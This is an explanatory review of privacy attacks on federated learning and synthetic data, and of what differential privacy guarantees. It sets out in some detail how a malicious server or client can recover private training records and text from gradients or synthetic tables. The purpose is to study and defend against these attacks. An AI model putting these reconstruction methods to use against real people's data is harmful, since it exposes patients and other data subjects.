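*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious server can recover one client's update from the sum, however many clients take part. The server sends the real model to the target and sends every other client a model that produces an update of zero whatever data the client holds.

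If A is the target, A still sends 47. B now sends $0 - 30 + 45 = 15$ and C sends $0 - 12 - 45 = -57$. The masks still cancel, and the sum is 5, which is A's update. The server can then run any attack that works on individual updates.

The server can easily make a model that produces zero updates. In many networks, a neuron switches off and has a gradient of zero whenever its weighted sum is zero or negative, so the server only has to set the neuron's weights to zero and its bias to a negative number. Switching off the right neurons removes almost the whole gradient. The attack also works when clients take several local steps, because the other clients send back the switched-off model unchanged and the server can subtract it.

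The leading secure aggregation protocols came with proofs of security against a malicious server, and Pasquini and colleagues used exactly the same threat model. Their attack would work even against a perfect protocol. The proofs still guarantee that the server learns nothing beyond the sum of the inputs, but they treat those inputs as fixed. In federated learning, the server influences each input by choosing the model from which the client computes it. People had relied on proofs about the protocol to establish the security of the whole system.

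Clients could notice that their gradients are all zero and drop out. If only the target remains, the protocol has too few clients to reveal anything. But Pasquini and colleagues also built a version of the attack that is much harder to notice. To check whether the target holds a particular photograph, the server trains the target's copy of the model so that two chosen parameters receive a non-zero gradient only when that photograph is in the batch. It switches off the same two parameters in everyone else's copy and leaves the rest working. In tests on small images, the attack detected the photograph every time it was present. Its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images, with some false alarms from similar pictures.

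Pasquini and colleagues proposed two checks that would stop both versions:

- **Comparing models.** Each client signs a fingerprint of the model it received and sends it to the others through the server. Anyone who sees a mismatch stops. This sometimes needs an extra round of communication.
- **Tying the masks to the model.** Each pair calculates its mask from its shared secret and the model it received. If A and B received different models, A might add 30 while B subtracts 71. The masks no longer cancel, and the server gets a meaningless number. This needs no extra round.

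Both checks require clients to have a trustworthy way to learn each other's cryptographic keys. Neither suits asynchronous systems, which deliberately combine updates from different versions of the model.

### Planting the same trap for everyone

The checks make sure that all clients receive the same model, but the server can still send them all a malicious one. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl et al., 2021) describes such a model. The server adds a large layer at the front of the network, with neurons that respond to a simple property of an image, such as its brightness.

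Suppose a batch contains images with brightness 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and three neurons respond to images brighter than 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron's gradient combines all three images, and the second neuron's combines only the brighter two. If the server has arranged the later weights so that each image contributes equally to both neurons, subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves only the darkest image's contribution. The server can then recover that image with the division described earlier, without any search. The method can also work on a sum over many clients, because the sum is the gradient of a larger batch. The server needs enough neurons to separate the images and some idea of how brightness varies in the clients' data.

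Du and colleagues describe a related attack by Boenisch and colleagues (2021), who adjusted the first layer's existing parameters so that each neuron responds to a single example. The attack worked only on simple, fully connected networks. Du and colleagues consider malicious servers unrealistic because a client could easily spot strange layers or large parameter changes. Carletti and colleagues' survey found that researchers had long dismissed these attacks for that reason, but that newer versions use changes that are hard to detect.

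In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) respond with checks that a client can run on its own. The checks flag statistically improbable patterns in the weights and abnormal losses and gradients, and the paper reports that they detected the newer attacks effectively. The result needs repeating with adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the checks.

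The protection also depends on who controls the software that runs the checks. For a phone keyboard, the company that operates the server usually writes the software on the phone too. The checks could then catch an intruder who has taken over the server, but they offer little protection against the company itself. Hospitals that run their own software are better protected.

### Recovering text from the sum

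Most of the evidence for the defenders comes from images. Text is different because it consists of separate words that an attacker can test one by one, whereas a reconstructed image can be slightly wrong everywhere.

DAGER, an attack that Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, exploits this. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's *hidden dimension*. Part of the gradient is a combination of the lists for the tokens in the batch. If the hidden dimension were three and the batch had two tokens, an attacker could use the gradient to find a plane in three-dimensional space that contains both tokens. The attacker could then check every token in the vocabulary, and almost none except the true two would lie on the plane. With three tokens, the combinations would normally fill the whole space, so every token would pass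 the test and the attacker would learn nothing from it. DAGER can therefore recover batches of up to 128 sentences, but it fails once the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension, which is 768 in one small model.

Adding up the updates of several clients easily exceeds this limit. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, found a way past it. Their attacker is an ordinary client, who follows the protocol and never sees anyone else's update. The client compares the model before and after a round to calculate the average gradient, and subtracts its own contribution. It then works through a loop:

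1. List the tokens that the other clients used, which many models reveal through the non-zero rows that Melis and colleagues exploited.
2. Build candidate sentences from these tokens, using the gradient of the output layer and the model's own sense of which sentences are fluent.
3. Calculate the gradient that each candidate would produce. If the sentence was really in the data, the traces of its different tokens should all appear in the average at the same strength. Accept only candidates that pass.
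4. Subtract the gradients of the accepted sentences from the average, and start again with what is left.

The subtraction matters because sentences obscure one another. In one test, four clients each had 32 sentences from film reviews, totaling 2,048 tokens, and the model had a hidden dimension of 768. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly. Repeated subtraction raised this to 100 and produced no false sentences. Across all their experiments, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from averages containing up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. They also recovered names, phone numbers and a street address from a set of company emails.

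DAGER and two other attacks recovered no exact sentences in the same tests, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. DAGER cannot recover the last token of a sentence in this kind of training, so a sentence it otherwise recovers perfectly does not count as exact.

The new attack also has limits. Shrikanth and colleagues assume that each client contributes one raw gradient, with no added noise, and trains all the model's parameters. They report the same recovery rate across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates, which suggests the attack does not depend on the single gradient. The full method works only on a particular type of language model. On GPT-2, which has a different structure, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were correct. Accuracy also fell on long passages, and recovery approached zero in the largest averages. The attack may therefore fail in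 a round with hundreds of phones, but a few hospitals or banks training a model together would be much closer to the test conditions.

Every level of random noise tested reduced exact recovery to zero, as did FedAdam, a different way for the server to apply the average. Limiting the size of the gradients (clipping) had no effect. Shrikanth and colleagues point out that an attack designed around FedAdam might still succeed, and so might one designed around noise that has no proven guarantee.

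Secure aggregation does not help against this attack, because it hides only individual updates and the attack uses their average, which the system has to reveal to improve the shared model. Averaging over a larger group makes the attack harder by mixing in more text, but this is true with or without secure aggregation. The attacker doesn't automatically learn which client wrote a sentence, though a recovered email that contains its author's name and phone number identifies them.

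### When reconstruction works

| Attacker and conditions | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Passive server; a few small images, one local step, early in training | Works | Du and colleagues |
| Passive server; small images, four or more local steps | Mostly fails with the attacks tested | Du and colleagues |
| Passive server; large photographs, modern classifiers in training mode | Mostly fails, even with one image; FedLeak's results dispute how general this is | Valadi and colleagues; Fan and colleagues |
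| Passive server; object detectors in training mode | Fails | Valadi and colleagues |
| Passive server; tables of patient data | Not tested in the feasibility study; other researchers dispute that such data are safer | Valadi and colleagues; *No More Guessing* |
| Malicious server; secure aggregation, different models for different clients | Isolates the target's update, whatever the number of clients; fails if clients check that their models match | Pasquini and colleagues |
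| Malicious server; the same planted model for everyone | Can work despite matching models; detectable in tests if clients inspect the model | Du and colleagues; Carletti and colleagues |
| Another client; short texts from a few clients, no noise | Works, with or without secure aggregation | Shrikanth and colleagues |
| Another client; very large amounts of text | Recovery approaches zero | Shrikanth and colleagues |
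| Another client; text with added noise | Current attack fails; an attack adapted to the noise is untested | Shrikanth and colleagues |

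## Is synthetic data private because its records are invented?

A hospital in a federated system shares model updates instead of its records, while one that publishes synthetic data shares a whole artificial table, which outsiders can analyse much as they would the original. Researchers badly need such access. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar et al., 2025) cites success rates between 0% and 58% for researchers who asked other research teams for individual-level data from earlier studies.

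Even some vendors of synthetic data don't think it is private merely because an invented record belongs to nobody. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the vendor Gretel, acknowledges that artificial records do not by themselves guarantee the privacy of the people in the original data.

### Fitting a generator and drawing from it

A generator is a model of what the rows of a table look like. The hospital fits it to the real table and then draws any number of new rows from it. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds in *The DCR Delusion*. The simplest, IndHist, counts how often each value occurs in each column, then uses those frequencies to fill each column of a new row separately. BayNet also learns which columns depend on each other. CTGAN trains a neural network to produce rows that a second network can't distinguish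 from real ones. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into plausible rows in many small steps.

These methods all set their parameters from the real rows, so one unusual row can change those parameters a lot, even if the method copies no rows. Suppose a hospital has six patients, with bills of 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 44 thousand dollars. Its generator learns only the mean and standard deviation of the bills, then draws new bills from a bell curve with those values.

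| Generator fitted to | Mean | Standard deviation | Synthetic bills above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six patients | 19 | 11.5 | About 30% |
| The five patients with ordinary bills | 14 | 2.8 | About 1 in 20,000 |

The hospital publishes six synthetic bills, none of which matches a real bill: 5, 8, 20, 21, 27 and 33. But an attacker who knows that a particular person had a huge bill, and that most of the hospital's bills are between 10 and 18, will notice the 27 and the 33. The generator would almost never have produced them without that person's record.

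The other patients are much better hidden. Removing the patient with the bill of 16 changes the mean from 19 to 19.6 and the standard deviation from 11.5 to 12.5, which are changes too small to detect from six synthetic bills.

### Attacks on unusual patients

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, tested whether this happens with real generators. They used census records and Texas hospital records, and their generators included BayNet and two designed to satisfy differential privacy, PrivBayes and PATE-GAN. They attacked one person at a time, using shadow models. The attacker runs the generator on many similar datasets, with and without the target's record, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups of synthetic tables apart. The attacker then applies the classifier to the table the hospital published to infer whether the target's record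 was used to generate it.

In the hospital experiments, attacks on people with very large bills succeeded when the classifier used only simple summaries of the synthetic table, such as means and medians, without checking for a copy of the target.

Stadler and colleagues measured each person's *privacy gain*, which is roughly how much an attacker's advantage falls when the hospital publishes synthetic data instead of the real table. They attacked five outliers in the hospital data. The gain was below 0.1 for two of them, so the synthetic data protected them hardly better than the real table would have. This happened even with generators that were supposed to be differentially private, a guarantee that should have ruled out such low gains. It happened partly because the code took the range of each column from the private data. Setting the ranges in advance raised the gain considerably, but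 it still fell short of the guarantee.

Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data either leave people open to such attacks or lose much of their value for analysis. Differential privacy protects an outlier by adding enough noise to hide whether that person's record was there, but the noise also distorts the statistics analysts want. In the six-patient example, the outlier moves the mean by 5, so the noise would have to make a mean of 14 hard to distinguish from 19, which would leave the published mean almost useless. A hospital with thousands of patients would need much less noise, because one bill has less effect on the mean.

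Later work has run into the same problem. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026) tested PATE-GAN and another differentially private generator, AIM. Neither properly captured the distributions in its training data, which the paper suggests may explain their low measured privacy risk.

### Could the outlier have been someone else?

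Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data*, object that Stadler and colleagues made the attacker's job too easy. If the example hospital's sixth patient had a bill of 42 instead of 44, the mean would be 18.7 and the synthetic bills would look much the same. An attacker who saw 27 and 33 among them could tell that somebody had a huge bill, but not who.

The datasets in the original experiment had about 1,000 records, and those without the target contained no comparable outlier, although the full hospital data had plenty. The classifier therefore only had to learn whether an outlier was present. When Sarmin and colleagues added a different outlier to the test datasets that lacked the target, the attack on BayNet wrongly reported the target as present much more often.

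The objection is a good one, but the new test has its own weakness, because Sarmin and colleagues did not retrain the attacker. The classifier had been trained to separate datasets with an outlier from datasets without one, but was then tested on distinguishing two similar outliers. An adaptive attacker would have trained on the new task and might have done better. Which experiment is more realistic also depends on what the attacker knows. A few huge bills in a national dataset could belong to any of many patients, but in a small town's hospital there may be only one such patient, and the neighbours may know who it is.

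Sarmin and colleagues also found that the comparison with older methods was uneven. Stadler and colleagues had compared synthetic data with *k-anonymity*, which makes each record indistinguishable from at least $k-1$ others on the columns that could identify someone. They lowered every value above the 95th percentile to that percentile before applying k-anonymity, but not before generating synthetic data. When Sarmin and colleagues capped the values for both methods, synthetic data gave a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness. However, capping removes the largest bills before the generator uses the data, so some of the protection came from capping rather than from inventing records.

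They argue, less convincingly, that the privacy guarantee failed because the datasets with and without the target came from different distributions. But differential privacy, as their own paper defines it, applies to any two datasets that differ in one record, however strange that record is. An outlier therefore can't break the guarantee the way faulty code can.

### Distance to closest record

Few companies run attacks like these on their own products, partly because the attacker has to train the generator many times. The usual check in industry is *distance to closest record*, or DCR. For a synthetic record $s$ and a training set $D$, it is

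$$\mathrm{DCR}(s) = \min_{r \in D} \mathrm{dist}(s, r)$$

The distance usually combines the differences between numerical values with a count of the categories that don't match. A tester calculates it for every synthetic record, then for every record in a *holdout set* of real records that the generator never saw. The tester typically compares the two sets of distances at the 5th percentile, to focus on the records closest to the training data. The dataset passes if the synthetic records are at least as far from the training data as the holdout records are.

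The example hospital's data would pass the test. The synthetic bills closest to real ones, 8 and 20, are each at a distance of 2, while holdout patients with bills of 11, 13 and 17 would each be at a distance of 1. The synthetic bills that reveal the outlier, 27 and 33, are 9 and 11 from the nearest real bill, so they make the dataset look *more* private.

Yao and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They combined three generators with three datasets, produced more than 10,000 synthetic datasets, and attacked 100 unusual records in each of the nine combinations. In seven combinations, every synthetic dataset passed DCR and two related checks. BayNet on UK census data had the worst result, with 12% of synthetic datasets failing at least one of the three checks and 1.1% failing DCR.

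They scored the attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack gives a higher score to a dataset made with the target's record than to one made without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. In most combinations, a large share of the targets had an AUC of at least 0.6, and some reached 0.8. On the UK census data, the attacks did equally well with or without the datasets that had failed.

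Diffusion models did no better. Yao and colleagues trained ten copies each of two diffusion models, and all 20 synthetic datasets passed DCR. An attacker without access to the model's internals could still identify more than 5% of members in most datasets, and more than 10% in some, without misclassifying any of the 200 non-members in each test as members. With full access to the model, the attacker could identify more than 20% of members for all ten copies of one model.

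The check can miss a leak that comes from a single rare value. In a dataset of 48,842 US census records, exactly one person's native country is "Holland-Netherlands". When this person's record was in the training data, 92% of the synthetic datasets from CTGAN contained that value, compared with none when it was left out. The attack's AUC was 0.94, yet all of these datasets passed the check. The country is only one of 15 columns, so it has little effect on the distance, and the synthetic records with the Dutch value were not the closest ones to the real person's record.

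Sarmin and colleagues' objection still partly applies. The synthetic data reveal that a Dutch-born resident of the United States was in the sample, but there is more than one such resident, so an attacker would need other information to learn which one it was.

### Detecting copies

Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, several of whom work for the synthetic data vendor Aindo, give a more favourable account of DCR. They inserted known risks into synthetic data and checked whether the common metrics responded. In one test they mixed real training records into the output, and in another they made the generators overfit, or learn the training data too closely. DCR responded well to both. On census data, its normalised score rose from about 0 to 1 as the share of leaked training records rose from none to all, and it reached 0.53 with the most overfitted version of one generator, RealTabFormer.

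These results agree with those of Yao and colleagues. Mixing in real records creates copies, and in that RealTabFormer test 87% of the synthetic records were also copies. DCR also detects near copies. On the Texas hospital data, only 1.6% of the overfitted generator's records were identical to real ones, but the score reached 0.48. So a company that fails the check has good reason not to publish its synthetic data. A pass shows that the generator hasn't closely reproduced many records, but it doesn't show that an unusual person's presence in the training data is hidden.

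Plasencia Palacios and colleagues also defend testing only against attackers who can see the synthetic data but not the generator. They argue that stronger attackers are uncommon in practice and that the company controls who can use the generator. This assumption is reasonable if the company publishes one file, but not if it lets customers run the generator.

### When the privacy score leaks

Another risk is that customers who can use the generator may also be able to see its privacy scores. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) presents ReconSyn, an attack that generates many synthetic datasets and uses their privacy scores to work out real records. It recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data, even though the synthetic datasets had scored as private.

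The six-patient example shows why a score can reveal so much. Suppose a customer could ask how far any amount is from the nearest real bill. The answer for 40 is 4, so there must be a real bill of 36 or 44. The answer for 46 is 2, so there must be one of 44 or 48. Together, the answers strongly suggest that somebody's bill was 44.

Training the generator with differential privacy does not stop ReconSyn. The company calculates its metrics from the real records without adding noise, so the guarantee does not cover the results it releases. The attack requires repeated access to both the generator and the metrics, so someone who only downloads a published file can't use it.

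### Synthetic text

Language models can produce synthetic versions of private text such as medical notes or customer reviews. A tester can check for leaks by inserting a made-up record, called a *canary*, into the training data and looking for traces of it in the output. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meeus and colleagues, *The Canary's Echo*, as evidence that canaries resembling the rest of the training text leak far more than random strings do. A likely reason is that a model asked for ordinary reviews will rarely produce a random string, even if it has memorised one. A tester who plants only random strings could therefore conclude that the synthetic text is safe when ordinary-looking private details are leaking.

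### What a panel of experts recommends

Pilgram and colleagues convened a panel of 13 specialists to seek agreement on how to measure the privacy of synthetic tables. The panel rated 11 statements in three anonymous rounds during 2024 and agreed on ten. It advised against reporting similarity metrics, such as distance to closest record (DCR), on their own. It recommended measuring whether an attacker could infer that someone's record was in the training data, or infer a sensitive attribute such as a diagnosis, and comparing the result with what the attacker could have guessed if that record had been left out.

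The panel also said that testers should not attack only records chosen in advance as "vulnerable", because the choice may miss the people at greatest risk. Yao and colleagues' results support this. When they attacked all 1,000 training records for BayNet on the US census data, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.8 on 54 records and at least 0.6 on 200. Their method for picking unusual records had missed many of these. Testers can still report the people at greatest risk separately, as Aerni and colleagues wanted, but they have to measure everyone's risk first.

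Membership tests can also measure the wrong risk. Suppose the training data describe 1,000 of the 2,172 young people with HIV in a city. The usual fear is that an attacker who discovers that someone is in the data will learn that the person has HIV. But the usual test draws its non-members from the same population, so the simulated attacker already knows that everyone tested has HIV. A random person from that group has a 46% chance of being in the data. Among all 322,835 young people in the city, the chance is about 0.3%, so an attacker who doesn't already know who has HIV would identify members much less reliably than the test suggests.

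The panel was cautious about differential privacy too. It agreed that epsilon, which sets the strength of the guarantee, adequately measures risk only when it is close to zero, and that testers should still run the same attacks on differentially private data. The panel remained uncertain about a proposed threshold for acceptable membership risk. Some members thought any default number would encourage people to ignore context.

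### What researchers and vendors claim

Zhao and colleagues examined how machine learning researchers justify their privacy claims. They used a program to search about 18,000 papers from the ICML, NeurIPS and ACL conferences in 2024 and 2025 for phrases showing that a paper used synthetic data, mentioned privacy, and referred to a formal guarantee or an attack. Among the ICML 2025 papers that used synthetic data, a small minority mentioned privacy and also referred to a formal guarantee or an attack.

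Keyword searches can't establish how many of these papers made unsupported claims. The searches counted the word "confidential" or any mention of European data protection law as privacy language, and nearly all NeurIPS papers qualified, largely because the conference requires an ethics statement. The searches probably also missed some unsupported claims, because they counted "epsilon" and "delta" as signs of a formal privacy method, and mathematicians use both terms for many other things. A review of 92 papers on synthetic data, which Plasencia Palacios and colleagues cite, offers more direct evidence. It found that 78 of the papers covered privacy uses, but only 39 measured privacy.

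Zhao and colleagues also compared the public documentation of seven commercial tools:

| Tool | Differential privacy | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Tonic.ai | Available, off by default | None |
| Hazy (SAS) | Mentioned | The vendor's own risk scores |
| YData | Available | Internal tests |
| Gretel | Optional | Internal tests |
| Syntho | None | Review by experts from the software company SAS |
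| MOSTLY AI | Unclear | Security certificates for the company |
| DataCebo | Available, with a stated epsilon | A bundled tool for measuring leakage |

The security certificates show that a company handles data carefully, but they don't show what its synthetic records leak. The paper's main table and appendix are also inconsistent about two companies. The table lists differential privacy as optional for MOSTLY AI, but the appendix says the company offers none. The table calls Syntho "audited", but the appendix reports no mention of a privacy audit.

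Zhao and colleagues propose a minimum standard. Authors should first state whether they use synthetic data as a practical way to reduce risk or as evidence of privacy. Those who use it only to reduce risk need not justify it further. Those who claim privacy should state three things:

- **Threat model:** who the attacker is and what inference the method is supposed to prevent.
- **Scope:** which risks the claim covers and which it leaves open.
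- **Evidence:** at least one of a differential privacy guarantee with its epsilon, an attack-based test, or a separate report of the risk to different groups.

This is compatible with the best argument for synthetic data, which is that it reduces the use of real records. A software developer who tests a program on invented patients doesn't need to see real ones, and an employee who loses a laptop full of synthetic records has exposed far less than one who loses the originals. These benefits don't depend on the data being anonymous. However, the standard is lenient about evidence. A differential privacy guarantee with a very large epsilon would meet it, although the expert panel would not consider such a guarantee informative without further tests.

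### The legal status of synthetic data

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous data. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues explain that data count as anonymous only if nobody can identify a person by any means "reasonably likely" to be used, taking into account cost, time and available technology. The law therefore requires a judgement about realistic attacks rather than protection against every conceivable one. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities set out three risks to check: whether someone can single out a person's record, link records about the same person, or infer information about them.

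Zhao and colleagues report that European authorities reject blanket claims that synthetic data are anonymous and want each case assessed. They cite the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, adopted in December 2024. They contrast this with Utah's Senate Bill 149 of 2024, which amended the state's consumer privacy law. By their account, the amended law treats synthetic data as non-personal if they contain no direct identifiers, without requiring any test of what an attacker could infer.

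The synthetic records that revealed the presence of the person from the Netherlands contained no name or address. On Zhao and colleagues' reading, Utah's approach would exempt such data, and people in the original dataset would have no right to see, correct or delete information in the synthetic version. The European approach would require someone to consider whether the records expose anyone. But Zhao and colleagues say European guidance rarely requires testing the data with an attack or stating a threat model, so a company may still be able to rely on a distance check.

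## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it leave out?

Distance checks on synthetic data failed because they test for only one kind of leak. A better standard had to be based on how much any release of statistics reveals, regardless of how the system works. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a system reveals its data if it answers too many questions too accurately.

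### The reconstruction theorem

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result using a dataset of $n$ people who each have one secret, such as whether they have a disease. The attacker knows everything else about them and can ask how many people in a group have the disease, but has to describe the group by known characteristics rather than by naming its members. The system's answers may be wrong by up to $\alpha n$.

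Suppose a system holds data on 1,000 people and each answer it gives may be off by up to 50. An attacker asks how many people in each possible group are ill, then picks any list of who is ill that fits all the answers to within 50. At least one list fits, because the true one does. The list the attacker picks may differ from the true one, but it can be wrong about at most 200 people. If it were wrong about more, it would mark either more than 100 ill people as healthy or more than 100 healthy people as ill. Take the first case. The attacker asked about exactly that group of ill people, and because the true count is over 100, the system must have answered more than 50. The attacker's list gives a count of zero for the group, which is more than 50 away from the answer, so the attacker would have rejected the list.

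In general, the attacker gets all but $4\alpha n$ of the secrets right, so answers with a 5% error ($\alpha = 0.05$) still expose at least 80% of them. This is most worrying when the secret is common. If only 5% of people were ill, an attacker could classify 95% of people correctly without using the answers, by calling everyone healthy.

Asking about every group takes $2^n$ questions, which is impractical. Dinur and Nissim also found a fast attack in which the number of random questions grows only roughly in proportion to $n$, but it works only if the errors are well below $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 32 for 1,000 people.

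The theorem applies however the system computes its answers, so a cleverer design can't avoid it. Cohen and colleagues report successful attacks on Diffix, a commercial system that tried to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory suggests is necessary. They also warn that preventing reconstruction is not enough to protect privacy. If a hospital deleted a random half of its records and published the rest, nobody could reconstruct the deleted half, but every patient in the published half would be exposed.

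### The definition

Differential privacy instead limits how much one person's data can affect the output. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of their 2006 paper, define it as follows. A randomised algorithm $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and for every set of outputs $S$,

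$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, this factor is about 1.1. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker's computing power or knowledge, even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset. It therefore still holds when new attacks appear or someone publishes other revealing data.

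The definition compares probabilities by their ratio because a small difference between them can still allow some people to lose all their privacy. If a hospital published each patient's full record with a probability of 1%, any one patient's presence would change the probability of any result by at most one percentage point, yet about 1% of patients would have their full records published. Differential privacy rules this out because the probability of publishing a patient's record is 1% if the record is in the data and zero if it isn't, which makes the ratio infinite.

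Most machine learning uses a looser version, which adds a small allowance, delta, to the right-hand side:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The hospital's lottery would satisfy differential privacy with a delta of 1%, so delta has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people, $n$. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly by Google researchers, gives $1/n^{1.1}$ as an example.

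### Two ways to add noise

Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, satisfies the definition. Each person answers an embarrassing yes-or-no question as follows:

1. Flip a coin. If it lands heads, answer truthfully.
2. If it lands tails, flip again. Answer yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is.

A person gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. A person whose true answer is yes is therefore three times as likely to say yes as a person whose true answer is no. Epsilon is the natural log of this ratio, $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

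Anyone can deny that their answer was true, but the surveyor can still estimate how many people have done the embarrassing thing. If 300 of 1,000 people have done it, the expected number of yes answers is $300 \times 3/4 + 700 \times 1/4 = 400$. If nobody had done it, the expected number would be 250, and each person who has done it adds half a yes on average. From 400 yes answers, the surveyor therefore estimates that $(400 - 250) / 0.5 = 300$ people have done it, with a typical error of about 27.

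If people trust the surveyor with their true answers, the surveyor can count them exactly and add noise only to the total. The *sensitivity* of a statistic is the most that one person's data can change it, which is 1 for a count. Dwork and colleagues proved that it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of sensitivity divided by epsilon. For the same epsilon of $\ln 3$, the typical error is then only about 1.3. This accuracy requires the surveyor to hold everyone's true answers, which a thief could steal.

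The noise must be large enough to hide the largest effect that any one person *could* have on the result. Suppose the six-patient hospital caps bills at $50,000 and publishes the average bill with an epsilon of 1. One patient can change the total by up to $50,000, so the noise in the average has a standard deviation of about $12,000. With 6,000 patients, it would be about $12.

### The limit on membership inference

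Suppose an attacker sees the output of a differentially private system and has to say whether one person's record was in the data. Let $S$ be all the outputs that make the attacker say "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of such an output is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If not, it is the false positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \mathrm{FPR} + \delta$$

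The limit holds for each person separately, so it also protects people whose high exposure would not show up in an average score. The table shows the highest possible values when delta is small enough to ignore.

| Epsilon | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.001% FPR | Attacker's belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 0.0011% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.0027% | 73% |
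| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 0.0074% | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 3% | 99.97% |

At an epsilon of 1, an attacker who wrongly labels one non-member in 1,000 as a member can correctly identify at most about 2.7 members in 1,000. At an epsilon of 8, the formula's limit on the true positive rate is 298%, so it rules out nothing. Applying the definition to the attacker's "not a member" answers lowers the limit only to 99.97%.

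Even at a much lower false positive rate, an epsilon of 8 allows a harmful attack. In the hospital example, with 1,000 patients among a million other people, an attack could name 30 patients and only 10 outsiders without violating the guarantee, so three out of four accusations would be right.

The last column comes from the same ratio, because seeing the output can multiply the attacker's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The resulting probability depends heavily on the attacker's initial estimate. In the example of young people with HIV, an attacker who knew only that someone was a young person in the city put the chance that this person was in the data at 0.3%. With an epsilon of 1, the output could raise this to at most about 0.8%.

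### Post-processing and composition

Differential privacy is practical partly because its guarantee survives *post-processing*. Nothing anyone does with a private output can weaken the guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the original data. So a company can publish a differentially private model and let people query it forever. The privacy scores that ReconSyn exploited were not post-processing, because they came from the real records.

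*Composition* means that the epsilons of separate releases add up. In an example from Near and colleagues, ten analyses of one dataset, each with an epsilon of 0.1, have a total epsilon of at most 1. An organisation can therefore set a total in advance, called a *privacy budget*, and stop answering queries when it runs out. Dinur and Nissim showed that too many accurate answers destroy privacy, and the budget sets the limit on the number of answers for a given accuracy.

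Composition also works across organisations that don't coordinate. If two hospitals each publish statistics with an epsilon of 1, a patient of both has a guarantee with a combined epsilon of 2. Dwork and colleagues note that under many other natural definitions of privacy, guarantees can't be added this way.

### Training a model with DP-SGD

Training a model is like answering a long series of questions about the data, because each step uses a new gradient. DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes every step private:

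1. Pick a random batch, giving each example the same small chance of being in it.
2. Calculate each example's gradient separately.
3. *Clip* any gradient longer than a limit $C$ by shrinking it to length $C$ without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise from a bell curve to every entry of the sum. The standard deviation of the noise is $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is called the noise multiplier.
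5. Divide by the expected batch size and adjust the model's parameters as usual.

In the earlier example of federated averaging, the two phones had gradients of (−18, −6) and (−4, −4), with lengths of about 19 and 5.7. Clipping them to length $C = 5$ gives (−4.7, −1.6) and (−3.5, −3.5), which add up to (−8.3, −5.1). If $\sigma$ is 1, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 5, so it nearly hides the sum. With 10,000 similar examples, the sum would be about 5,000 times larger, but the noise would still have a standard deviation of 5.

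Clipping ensures that no example, however unusual, can move the sum by more than $C$, and the noise hides a change of that size. A program called a privacy accountant then computes the total epsilon over all the steps. It uses tighter composition rules than simple addition, which would give a total too large to be useful after thousands of steps.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used DP-SGD to train Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, from scratch. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips, with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch. The noise multiplier was only 0.61, so the noise in any one step was typically smaller than the largest contribution a sequence could make. The guarantee also relies on random sampling, because an attacker can't tell which steps used a given sequence. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, enough for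 about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence had roughly a one in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch.

### Which epsilon, and whose?

People argued mostly about whether anyone could break federated learning and synthetic data. A correct proof of differential privacy settles that question for the attacks it covers. People then argue about how large epsilon may be, whom the guarantee protects and how much it reduces accuracy.

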